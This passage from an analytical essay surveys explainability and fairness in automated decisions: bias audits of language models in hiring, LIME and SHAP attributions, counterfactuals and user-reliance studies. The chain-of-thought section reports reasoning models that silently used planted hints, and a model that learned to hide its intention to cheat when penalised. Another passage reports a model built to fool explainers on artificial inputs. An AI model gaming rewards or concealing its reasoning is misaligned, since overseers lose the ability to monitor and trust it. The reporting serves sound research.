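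In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Edwards and Veale describe the search for a right to an explanation in EU data protection law as "at best distracting". They argue that such a right can create an illusion of a remedy, which they call the "transparency fallacy" and compare to the consent people give by accepting privacy policies they never read. They would keep individual rights but put more effort into checking systems before launch and letting independent watchdogs complain without waiting for a victim. The watchdogs would need access to training data, inputs, outputs and models, perhaps in secure facilities like those that statistics offices provide for confidential records.

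Outsiders can learn something without that access. *Slave to the Algorithm?* describes how Latanya Sweeney, a researcher at Harvard, searched for 2,184 racially associated names and recorded the advertisements Google's system delivered. On one of the two websites she studied, a Black-identifying name was 25% more likely to bring up an advertisement suggesting an arrest record. Sweeney could not see inside the system, so she could not tell whether Google, the advertisers or society was to blame.

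### The comparison with medicines

Some people think proven accuracy is enough. In an article for the RSA, a British charity, the philosopher and former software developer Leonard made the same comparison with poorly understood medicines that London did. A doctor can explain a prescription by saying that the drug has cured similar patients. Leonard thinks a lender must likewise explain its decision, but that the prediction behind it needs only a good record. The system should predict at least as well as a trained person, and no more accurate system should be readily available. On this view, explaining the prediction would add little, because someone refused a mortgage for lack of a credit history cannot use that fact to prove they would have repaid.

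Leonard's example suits the argument because the applicant really had no credit history. The applicant in the loan example, however, could use an explanation, since one of the missed payments was a mistake. Leonard also assumes that models people can explain are far less accurate, but Rudin disputes this with evidence from credit data.

A deeper problem with the comparison to medicines is that an accuracy test does not show whether refusing people does any good. A drug trial measures a treatment's effect by comparing patients who take the drug with patients who do not, while an accuracy test measures only how well a score predicts. Doctors and patients also usually want the same result, whereas a lender may profit from a rule that is unfair to borrowers. The hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, yet it passed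 over sicker Black patients. Leonard wants systems tested for bias as well as accuracy, but testing for bias requires a standard of fairness, which a record of correct predictions does not provide.

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, also puts testing ahead of describing a system's mechanism, but would test for more than accuracy. A model might correctly learn that well-dressed borrowers repay more often. Kroll thinks reviewers should still reject it, because nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy and borrowers could easily exploit the rule. Kroll recommends the approach used in aircraft design, where engineers first state properties that must always hold, such as that a pilot's control always moves the right part of the plane, and then design the plane to meet them. A bank could similarly require that changing an applicant's name never changes the score.

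### Two applications that differ in one detail

A paired test checks a requirement like this by comparing the results of two applications that differ in one detail, such as the applicant's name in Karvonen and Marks's study. Economists first used the method on human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* applies it to 14 language models, with 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for 6,006 real American job postings. One candidate in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model saw one candidate at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

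Pairs that receive the same answer twice reveal no difference. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the White-named candidate gets a "yes", and c the number in which only the Black-named candidate does. Then

gap = (b − c) / (number of pairs)

For GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, b was 953 and c was 443, so the gap was 510 / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. To check whether chance could explain this, the researchers calculated

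(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

If names made no systematic difference, this figure would exceed 3.84 only about one time in 20, so 186 is far beyond what chance would produce. The later models gave quite different results.

| Model | Released | Gap in percentage points (positive favours White names) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
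| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (could be chance) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (could be chance) |

For comparison, an experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies found that employers favoured White names by 1.6 points.

Names can change many decisions even when the gap is small. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of them. The gap implies that about 2,180 of these favoured the Black-named candidate and 1,460 the White-named one, so most of the differences cancelled out. An auditor should report both the gap and the share of pairs with different answers, because a candidate who loses an interview over a name has a complaint even if someone else gains an interview.

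A model can also pass a test that changes only names and still respond to other clues, such as the languages and hobbies in Tan and colleagues' anonymised résumés. *Beyond the Name* (2026) used 620 résumés that all listed the same languages, and found that nine models could still identify candidates' backgrounds from the prose alone, with an overall success rate of 76%.

The design of the test also matters. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises Vohra and Ravikiran's study of hiring, lending and medical triage, in which applications differed only by name. At the usual one-in-20 standard, chance alone would produce about two apparent biases on average across their 36 planned comparisons, so they applied a stricter standard, which none of the comparisons met. Whether the models rated or ranked the applications affected the results about as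 much as the demographic differences did. An audit is therefore most informative when it copies the way the employer or lender uses the model.

### One applicant among thousands

A paired test on thousands of invented candidates cannot show why a real candidate was rejected. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names on average, but the name changed its answer in only 5.8% of pairs, so most of the Black candidates it rejected would have been rejected under a White name too.

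A tester can address part of this problem by testing one person's file. The bank could resubmit the loan application under another name, and then without one of the missed payments. The second change would remove the warning. This result is a counterfactual explanation obtained by experiment, so for a single case, testing the model partly overlaps with explaining it. But the tester has to know which detail to change, and only the applicant knows that the payment record is wrong.

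### Reasons written afterwards

Justification has a different weakness, because an organisation can write it after deciding on other grounds. When Babic and Cohen's racist judge cites a lack of remorse, each ruling could still contain the facts, law and argument that Górski asks for. Górski suggests that language models could write justifications for credit decisions, with logical rules to help guard against invented facts. But in Karvonen and Marks's résumé study, a language model gave plausible-sounding reasons that hid the effect of the candidate's name.

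Supporters of justification can reply that a bank commits itself to a rule when it gives a reason. If two missed payments justify this refusal, they should also count against other applicants with similar files, and an auditor can check whether they did. The judge's appeal to remorse would fail once someone compared the ruling with those on white defendants. Records from a model's development also help because they are harder to invent than an explanation given in court. However, a company that expects a lawsuit may write them with a judge in mind.

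Outside testing of the reasons given for a decision works only if those reasons are specific. An auditor can check "two missed payments" against thousands of other files, but "flight risk" could fit almost any defendant.

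## Whether an explanation of a model is true to the model

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output. An auditor's finding that a bank treats two missed payments consistently does not show that those missed payments produced a particular applicant's score. A duty to explain the model is of little use if the explanation is not faithful, because a refused applicant could spend a year correcting something that did not affect the decision.

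Anyone can compare an explanation of the invented loan model with its formula. Larger models need post-hoc explanations, which are usually feature attributions, counterfactuals or reasons written by a language model.

### How LIME and SHAP divide the credit

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains one output by fitting a simple model around it. The software invents many variations on the applicant's file, perhaps with one missed payment fewer or a higher income, and runs each through the bank's model. It then looks for a weighted sum of the features that gives nearly the same results, especially for the variations closest to the real file. As Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, set it out for a credit model, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

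Σ π(u) × (f(u) − g(u))² + Ω(g)

Here f is the bank's model, u is a variation, and π(u) is a weight that shrinks as u gets further from the real file. Ω(g) is a penalty for using many features. The explanation consists of the weights in g.

For the loan applicant, each missed payment changes the probability of default by roughly 0.12 near 0.40, and the recent move changes it by roughly 0.14. A close fit would use these amounts as weights, so LIME would rank the move first.

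SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint gain among the players of a game. The features are the players, and they divide the difference between this applicant's output and the average output. Let v(S) be the model's average output when only the features in the set S are known, and let n be the number of features. The share of feature i is

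φ_i = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set S of the other features. In other words, reveal the features one at a time, note how much the average output changes when feature i appears, and take the mean over all possible orders.

Suppose the average loan applicant has 0.4 missed payments, one in five has recently moved, and the two are unrelated. For a formula that only adds up points, SHAP gives each feature a share equal to its weight times the applicant's distance from the average. The applicant's two missed payments get 0.5 × (2 − 0.4) = 0.80 points and the recent move gets 0.6 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.48, so SHAP would rank the missed payments first.

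Both rankings correctly describe the same two-line formula. LIME's weights measure the effect of one more missed payment or a move, while SHAP's shares also depend on how unusual the applicant is. A letter that gave only "the main factor" would contain a different factor under each method.

### A feature the model never uses

Most models cannot run with features missing, so SHAP has to fill in the missing values before it can calculate v(S). The interventional version takes them from other people, whether or not they fit the rest of the applicant's file. The conditional version uses only values that occur together with the applicant's known features.

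An example from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, shows how much this choice matters. A model receives two features and simply returns the first, so f(x1, x2) = x1. In the data, x2 always equals x1. Suppose both are 1 for half of the people and −1 for the other half, which makes the averages 0, and take a person with x1 = x2 = 1. (Janzing and colleagues use 0 and 1 instead, which halves the credits below.)

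| Known features | Average output, interventional | Average output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only in the third row. If we know that x2 is 1, the conditional version infers that x1 must be 1 as well, but the interventional version still draws x1 at random. With two features there are two possible orders, so

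credit for x1 = ½ × [v(x1) − v(none)] + ½ × [v(both) − v(x2)]

The interventional version gives ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 to x1 and 0 to x2. The conditional version gives ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 to x1 and, by the same calculation, 0.5 to x2.

Suppose x1 is an applicant's neighbourhood and x2 is the applicant's race, in a city where each perfectly predicts the other. A bank that uses the interventional version can truthfully report that race contributed nothing. The conditional version gives race half the credit even though the model does not use it, so only this version reveals that neighbourhood is a proxy for race.

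Janzing and colleagues consider it a mistake to credit a feature that the model ignores. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think the right version depends on the purpose. They trained a model on loans from the company LendingClub and replaced each applicant's features with the average, one at a time, in the order each version ranked them. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking, so it is the better guide for an applicant who wants a different output. They also point out that the conditional version can expose a model's hidden dependence on a sensitive trait that its developers left out. In a model of mortality trained without body mass index, the conditional version still gave body mass index some credit, because it is correlated with features the model did use.

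However, an auditor cannot use the conditional version to find out which of two matching features the model uses. If the model returned x2 instead of x1, each would still get a credit of 0.5. Someone who suspects discrimination would need the interventional version to find out which features the model uses and the conditional version to find out what those features stand for.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) also identifies a technical weakness in each version. The conditional version requires another model of how the features are related, which may be wrong. The interventional version tests the model on unrealistic cases, such as x1 = −1 with x2 = 1, which never occurs in the example. A dishonest bank could exploit this. Pratama and Tseng cite research in which an adversary fooled both LIME and SHAP with a model that behaved differently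 on the artificial cases these methods create.

### How often explanations disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 21 had often seen the methods disagree about the same output. One had received two explanations of a loan denial that disagreed about whether a bankruptcy counted for or against the denial. The researchers then compared six methods. On a neural network they had trained on the COMPAS data, ten of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. LIME and SHAP agreed closely about images, though, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. In a separate survey, practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86% of their responses,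 they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

Pratama and Tseng found a similar pattern in a newer credit model they built from a public set of 32,581 loan applications. LIME and SHAP shared eight of their ten most important features, but LIME's top feature, owning a home outright, ranked eleventh under SHAP. An applicant shown ten features would see much the same list from either method, but an applicant shown only the top few would see quite different ones.

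Disagreement between explanation methods doesn't necessarily mean that one of them is wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that many of these methods compute different quantities, so there is no reason to expect them to agree. In the loan example, LIME and SHAP ranked the two factors differently, and neither was wrong. It would be more worrying if one method gave different answers to the same question.

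Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, tested this by running SHAP five times on the same model and the same cases. An exact calculation takes too long for most models, since 20 features require more than 500,000 combinations for each feature. The software therefore fills in missing values from a small sample of people, here 100, and each run used a new sample. For a neural network that predicted trouble with debt, the top feature differed in 42.9% of the pairs of runs. A better sampling method reduced this to 32.0%. Some explanations changed considerably even when the model gave its prediction a probability near 100%.

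Explanations were more stable on two smaller datasets, about credit and diabetes, where the most important feature kept its place in about 96–97% of runs. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of sorting numbers such as age into bands and found that the top of the ranking never moved. A bank should therefore measure the stability of explanations for its own model, and Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the spread over several runs. This can be slow, as one run over 9,000 cases took them about 24 hours.

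A stable explanation can still be misleading. Hwang and colleagues also replaced the random sample with a summary of typical people, which made the runs agree much better. But with one simple model, 89% of these explanations had noticeably different top three reasons from the explanation based on the full data, compared with 6% for random samples. A bank that chose its method for consistency could give an applicant the same misleading reasons every time it ran the explanation.

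*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) kept the explanation method fixed and changed the model. Across 24 datasets, it compared models that made the same predictions, and the correlation between their SHAP rankings was below 0.5 in 35.4% of comparisons. In its example, two models rate a defendant as high-risk, one mainly because of prior convictions and the other mainly because of age. Both explanations may be faithful, because the two models may work differently. But a court that chooses between equally accurate models also chooses which reason the defendant will be given.

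### Faithful by which measure?

Researchers have proposed tests of faithfulness to settle such disputes, but the tests conflict as well. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare several, including two that apply to an explanation that names a set of factors R:

sufficiency = (score with everything) − (score with only R)

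comprehensiveness = (score with everything) − (score without R)

A low sufficiency figure is good because it means the named factors are enough to produce the score, and a high comprehensiveness figure is good because it means the score depends on them. Suppose a model refuses anyone who has either a recent default or a court judgment for debt, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only the default gets the best possible result for sufficiency, because the default alone would cause a refusal, but the worst possible result for comprehensiveness, because the judgment would cause a refusal even without the default.

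Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring an explanation to be "faithful" is incomplete until someone decides what the explanation is supposed to state. They apply this to the notices that American lenders must send to refused applicants, which list the principal reasons for the refusal. In a hypothetical model, a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 points of risk, but neither adds any alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A Shapley calculation splits the 4 points equally between the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons would name the late payments and the inquiries. But if the figure for credit use is wrong, correcting it could remove all 4 points, more than correcting either of the named factors would, and the notice gives the applicant no reason to check that figure.

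Ranking each factor by what would happen if it alone changed would fix this notice but fail in other cases. For the applicant with a default and a court judgment, it would assign no importance to either, because changing one leaves the other in place and the decision stays the same.

An attribution also needs a reference, either another applicant or an average, to compare this applicant with. Shanklin and colleagues favour someone close to the approval threshold, because the notice should explain why the bank refused this person and not another. This is sensible, but the loan example has two such people, neither of whom triggers the warning. One has a single missed payment and a recent move, and the other has two missed payments and no move. The applicant's whole problem is one more missed payment when compared with the first person, but the move when compared with the second.

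### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, would leave the model's workings aside and tell people which facts would have led to a different result. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and adds that it would have offered the loan at £45,000. To produce such a statement, the bank looks for an altered file x′ that meets two conditions:

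- the model gives x′ the desired result;
- the distance between x′ and the real file x is as small as possible.

In a counterfactual, everything not mentioned stays the same. The bank only has to run altered files through the model, so it can keep the formula secret, and the applicant does not need to understand statistics. The EU's highest court has since suggested providing information of this kind. A counterfactual is also much easier to verify than an attribution, because anyone who can run the model can enter the altered file x′ and see whether the result changes.

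Many counterfactuals may pass that check. The loan applicant would have avoided the warning with one fewer missed payment or without the recent move. Which change is smaller depends on how the bank compares missed payments with moves, which the model does not determine. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) used three search methods on one refused applicant in a German credit dataset, and each found a set of changes that would have secured approval. The methods agreed on the most important feature but not on the importance of the others. Wachter and colleagues accept that many counterfactuals can be valid and suggest giving people several, chosen partly according to what each person can change.

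That last criterion can hide errors in the data. Nobody can undo a missed payment, so a bank that leaves out impossible changes would tell the loan applicant only about the move. The applicant might then wait a year and reapply with the false entry still on file. The statement "With one missed payment fewer, you would have avoided the warning" can't be followed as advice, but it would alert an applicant who never missed that payment to the error.

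Some counterfactuals are possible to follow but absurd. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) searched for the smallest single change that would reverse a refusal in a credit risk model. It found an applicant whom the model rejected but would have accepted had they requested 38 more. This counterfactual is faithful to the model. It would encourage people to borrow more than they need if given as advice, but it is strong grounds for a complaint because the bank would struggle to defend such a rule.

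### Reasons that a language model writes

Loan officers and applicants rarely want a table of numbers, so some developers use a language model to turn the attributions into sentences. Pratama and Tseng built such a system and checked one of its explanations. The applicant had an income of $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture, and the credit model estimated a 94% chance of default. According to the attributions, the size of the loan was by far the main reason for that estimate. The generated explanation left out the loan size and gave the applicant's age, income and business plans as the reasons, although all three had lowered the estimate.

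This is a single case involving a language model that was very small by current standards, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen. Pratama and Tseng suspect that the model relied on common beliefs about credit, such as that ventures are risky, instead of the figures in its prompt. They recommend a simple automatic check that compares each factor in the text with the attributions and replaces the text with a standard template if they conflict. The check can only establish that the text matches the attributions, which may themselves be unfaithful.

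A language model that makes the judgement itself can also be asked to write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. To test whether this reasoning is faithful, researchers change something in the prompt and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the reasoning should mention what they changed. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes two early experiments. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that superficial cues in a prompt could change a model's answer, and that the model then wrote a plausible argument for the new answer. Lanham and colleagues instead cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that models could still reach the correct answer, so in those cases the answer cannot have depended on the written steps.

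Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to work through problems at length. *Lie to Me*, a 2026 paper on the faithfulness of these models, reports an earlier comparison in which three of them were substantially more faithful than models without this training, though the comparison covered only one kind of hint. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic planted several kinds of hint in test questions and found that reasoning models often used a hint without mentioning it.

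These planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found the same problem with ordinary questions. For example, a model would give the same answer to two questions that contradict each other, with a different argument each time. Reasoning models did better but were still not entirely faithful. Karvonen and Marks's résumé study shows how this can affect the person a decision is about, since the names changed some decisions but never appeared in the reasons.

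Like paired tests of résumés, these tests catch an omission only if the researcher thought to change the right detail. *Lie to Me* also cites work that separates faithfulness from "monitorability", because a model's reasoning can look faithful and still omit a key factor.

Training can make the omissions worse. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, 2025). The model kept cheating but learned to hide its intention. The researchers therefore advise developers against putting strong pressure on what a model writes in its reasoning. If a bank penalised its model for citing an applicant's neighbourhood, the neighbourhood might disappear from the model's stated reasons but still affect its decisions.

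### Simpler models and Explanation Cards

Rudin recommends using an interpretable model, so that nobody has to estimate what the model does. This avoids most of the problem, but someone still has to choose a summary, since LIME, SHAP and comparisons with the two reference applicants gave different "main factors" even for the invented loan formula. However, a person who has the whole formula doesn't need a ranking and can work out what any correction to the file would change.

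*We Need Explanation Cards*, a 2026 proposal by researchers in Tübingen and Budapest, is meant for models that stay complex. An Explanation Card accompanies a post-hoc explanation and states which conclusions the reader can and cannot draw from it. In the proposal's example, a lender refuses a 32-year-old with $4,000 in the bank and advises raising the balance to $14,000. The applicant plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. The plan assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough and that being two years older makes no difference. With a complicated model, either assumption could be false, and the applicant has no way to know.

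The bank can find out by testing nearby cases. In a sample card for a model trained on German credit data, the bank advises the applicant to open a savings account and put in 100 marks. It says that any larger amount will also work, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, but that a new job or another dependant could change the result. The researchers prove that a counterfactual gives no reliable information about the model's behaviour if small changes to both the original file and the altered one can invalidate it. The card would disclose how much the applicant's details can vary before the counterfactual stops holding.

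They also designed a card for SHAP, intended for a doctor. In one of their examples, the model would predict a lower risk if the patient were older, but the SHAP values for age rise with age among similar patients, so the doctor might conclude the opposite. Changing the patient's age also changes the contributions of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, and a chart for age alone does not include those changes. The card adds the range of actual changes in the prediction. If the range is very wide, the doctor can see that the chart is no guide to how age affects the prediction.

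A card seems clearly better than a bare attribution or counterfactual, and a provider could generate much of the text automatically. But the researchers have not yet tested whether cards reduce misunderstandings, and the SHAP card is still rather technical. The method also relies on the provider to test its own model honestly. A card describes the model at the time of the refusal, so its advice may be out of date if the bank retrains the model while the applicant is saving.

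### Accurate about the model, misleading about the decision

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) notes that an explanation can be perfectly faithful and still contain no tangible information, for instance if it only repeats the prediction. A more detailed explanation can also leave out what matters most, because it starts from the facts the model received. A faithful explanation of the loan refusal would correctly report that two recorded missed payments raised the score, but not that one of them was recorded in error.

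Pratama and Tseng found a subtler example in their credit model. One feature was a grade from A to G that the lender had already given each loan, and they believe it reflected the applicant's earlier defaults. With the grade available, the model made little use of the separate record of defaults, which ranked sixteenth of 17 features. A notice based on these attributions would cite the grade and omit the defaults. It would be accurate about the model, but an applicant with a default wrongly on record would not learn that this had affected the decision unless someone asked where the grade came from.

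A faithful explanation also does not establish that people are right to rely on the output as much as they do. In a check on 500 cases, the same model's estimates differed from the actual default rates by about 12 percentage points on average, although Pratama and Tseng had set the acceptable limit at 5 points. These estimates determine whether the loan officer sees "high", "moderate" or "low" risk. An attribution could correctly divide an estimate of 30% among the applicant's income, loan and grade without showing the officer that the real risk might be closer to 20% or 40%.

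## Whether seeing an explanation improves people's decisions

Many researchers hope that an explanation will show people when to rely on a model and when to doubt it. A loan officer who sees that a model's warning is based on two missed payments might follow it if the rest of the file looks equally bad, and override it if the applicant has paid on time ever since. If explanations reliably worked this way, explaining the model would also teach officers to interpret its output well, so it would matter much less which of the two was explained.

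The model's output can be right or wrong, and the loan officer can accept or reject it, so there are four cases. The invented numbers below describe 100 loan files before and after a bank adds explanations to the officer's screen.

| | Officer accepts the output | Officer rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| Output right (80 files) | Correct decision: 60 → 68 | Under-reliance: 20 → 12 |
| Output wrong (20 files) | Over-reliance: 10 → 18 | Correct decision: 10 → 2 |

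The officer now accepts 86 outputs instead of 70, and would probably say in a survey that the system had become more trustworthy. But the officer still makes 70 correct decisions, because they accept eight more right outputs and eight more wrong ones.

The officer may even make more correct decisions without becoming more discerning. An officer who accepted every output would get 80 decisions right, ten more than before, but would contribute nothing. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found this problem in earlier studies that had reported benefits from explanations. In one of them, people trying to spot fake reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% when shown the model's output and an explanation, but the model alone was right 87.0% of the time. Anything that made these people agree with the model more often would have raised their scores.

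### Apartments, reviews and mazes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested the kind of short formula that Rudin recommends. Over four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw the formula, which in its simplest version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw only the predicted price. The models used either two or eight facts about an apartment but made almost identical predictions.

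People who saw the two-fact model's formula were the best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it better. However, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-fact model as a black box. Following the model more closely would have helped them, because it was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments.

The experiment also included apartments that the formula badly overpriced, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected its price for this apartment less than people who could not. For another apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with any version of the model made worse estimates than people with no model. A second experiment, with prices closer to those in the rest of the United States, gave much the same results.

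Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula's numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, people made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who saw the formula were no longer worse at correcting the model's mistakes. In the fourth, some people saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message didn't explain how the model worked, but it improved their estimates, and seeing the formula no longer put them at a significant disadvantage.

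Bansal and colleagues gave explanations a better chance to help by choosing cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlights on the words that most influenced the recommendation.

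For the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. Together they were right 89% of the time when people saw the confidence figure, and 88% when the AI also explained its recommendation. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks. They tended to help when the AI was right, but when it was wrong they made people less accurate on the beer reviews and the logic questions, as in the invented loan example. This did not happen with the book reviews, perhaps because most of the AI's mistakes there were easy to spot.

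Participants still found some of the explanations useful. Among people judging beer reviews, 70% of those who saw highlights chosen by a researcher rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. A bank that asked its officers whether explanations were useful could therefore get an encouraging answer even if their decisions had not improved.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found a task in which explanations did help. Participants decided which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from an AI that was wrong one time in five. The explanation highlighted a route to the suggested exit, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall. In small and medium mazes, people accepted wrong suggestions equally often with and without the route. In large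 mazes, those who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

Vasconcelos and colleagues think that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. In a simplified form of their account, someone checks an output when

(chance that it is wrong) × (value of catching the mistake) > (effort of checking)

If one output in five is wrong and catching a mistake is worth half an hour of an officer's time, checking each output is worthwhile if it takes less than six minutes. Following a highlighted line through a large maze is much quicker than solving it, but in a small maze the line saves little effort. Across five studies with 731 people, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the explanation was easier to read or when correct answers paid more. This suggests that over-reliance is partly a choice about effort, which a bank could influence by giving officers more time.

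If the highlighted route passes through a wall, the person can see that the suggested exit is wrong. Most explanations of a credit score offer no such check. A feature attribution can show the officer that missed payments added 1.0 to the total, but nothing on the screen can prove that the applicant will repay. The closest equivalent to the wall would be a record from the former lender showing that the applicant had made a payment listed as missed.

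### Pooled results and professionals

The best recent summary is by Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, who combined 33 studies of tasks with right and wrong answers. To compare different tasks, Haag used

effect = (average score with explanations − average score without) / (standard deviation of scores)

AI support with explanations had an effect of 0.52 compared with no support. Compared with the AI's output alone, the effect was only 0.09, based on 7,706 participants. If scores follow a bell curve, 0.09 means a random person who saw explanations would outscore a random person who saw only the output about 52.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no benefit.

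Even this estimate may be too high. The effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, for example from poorly documented randomisation. In studies with a low risk it was 0.05, which could be due to chance. The effect did not differ significantly between feature attributions, counterfactuals and similar past cases.

When Haag removed five unusual results, most of the variation between studies disappeared and the average stayed at about 0.10. Explanations of the usual kinds therefore seem to have little effect on accuracy in most of the settings researchers have tried, rather than large benefits in some and serious harm in others. The figures do not separate the four cases in the table, so they cannot be used to tell how often a small gain came from people agreeing more.

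Online workers may not care much about beer reviews or know much about apartments, so studies of professionals could give different results. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 13 studies that measured whether explanations changed how well clinicians performed with AI. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that clinicians did worse. In two studies, clinicians trusted the AI less after it explained incorrect advice, as supporters of explanations hope.

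Another review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, is more favourable, reporting better diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies. However, many of these studies compared clinicians' accuracy before and after they received help, so some of the improvement may have come from the AI's output rather than its explanations. In one study, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% when doctors received both together. Counting studies also gives a small trial the same weight as a large one. Haag's comparison with the output alone is therefore better evidence of what explanations add, although it is not specific to medicine.

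Explanations may be more useful before people start work on individual cases. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which experts made predictions in their own field for money and could hand any of them over to an AI. Experts who first received an explanation of the AI's overall logic became better at judging their own ability, and they delegated more often and more effectively. A bank could include such an explanation in officers' training. But an officer who handed a case over completely would turn decision support into a solely automated decision, which the law may restrict.

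The same explanation can also affect people differently. In their loan-approval experiment, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), Cau and Spano measured participants' "need for cognition", meaning how much they enjoy thinking hard. When the AI was wrong and not very confident, explanations of single outputs reduced over-reliance among people who scored low on this trait but increased it among those who scored high. The experiment found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups, so it is too early for a bank to choose explanations based on its officers' personalities.

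### Explanations that a language model writes

Language models usually give reasons for their answers without being asked. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how such reasons affect readers. They asked 308 American adults eight difficult yes-or-no questions, each shown with an answer from a fictional language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, but participants did not know this. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

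The researchers had ChatGPT write two one-paragraph explanations for each question, one supporting the correct answer and one supporting the wrong answer. These explanations are arguments for an answer and may have nothing to do with how a model reached it, so they are more like the justifications that some scholars want from banks than like a feature attribution.

Participants agreed with Theta's correct answers 67.2% of the time when it gave no explanation or sources. Adding an explanation raised this to 78.2%, but it also made people agree more often with wrong answers, so it mainly made them more trusting. Links to sources raised agreement with correct answers less than explanations did, but they lowered agreement with wrong ones, which helped people tell the two apart.

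People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. For example, Theta claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million, which makes the share slightly less than half. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and ChatGPT wrote the explanations in the summer of 2024. If newer models contradict themselves less often, their remaining mistakes may be harder to notice.

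The result for sources gives some support to the case for explaining the inputs. A link lets the reader compare an answer with evidence from outside the model, and a bank could similarly link "two missed payments" to the lenders' records. But checking sources doesn't always prevent mistakes. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people thought aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. They checked sources 30 times, and in four of those cases they still submitted ChatGPT's wrong answer.

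### How explanations seem to the people affected

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) note in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* that a refused applicant does not have to decide whether to accept the model's advice, and may want to understand the model mainly to appeal. Explanations that do little to help officers could therefore still help applicants.

One possible benefit is that people feel more fairly treated. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *‘It’s Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage’*, studied this with invented decisions about loans, insurance, promotions and frozen bank accounts, all of which went against the person concerned. In one, a computer denies a driver called Sarah the cheapest car insurance. Participants read one of four kinds of explanation:

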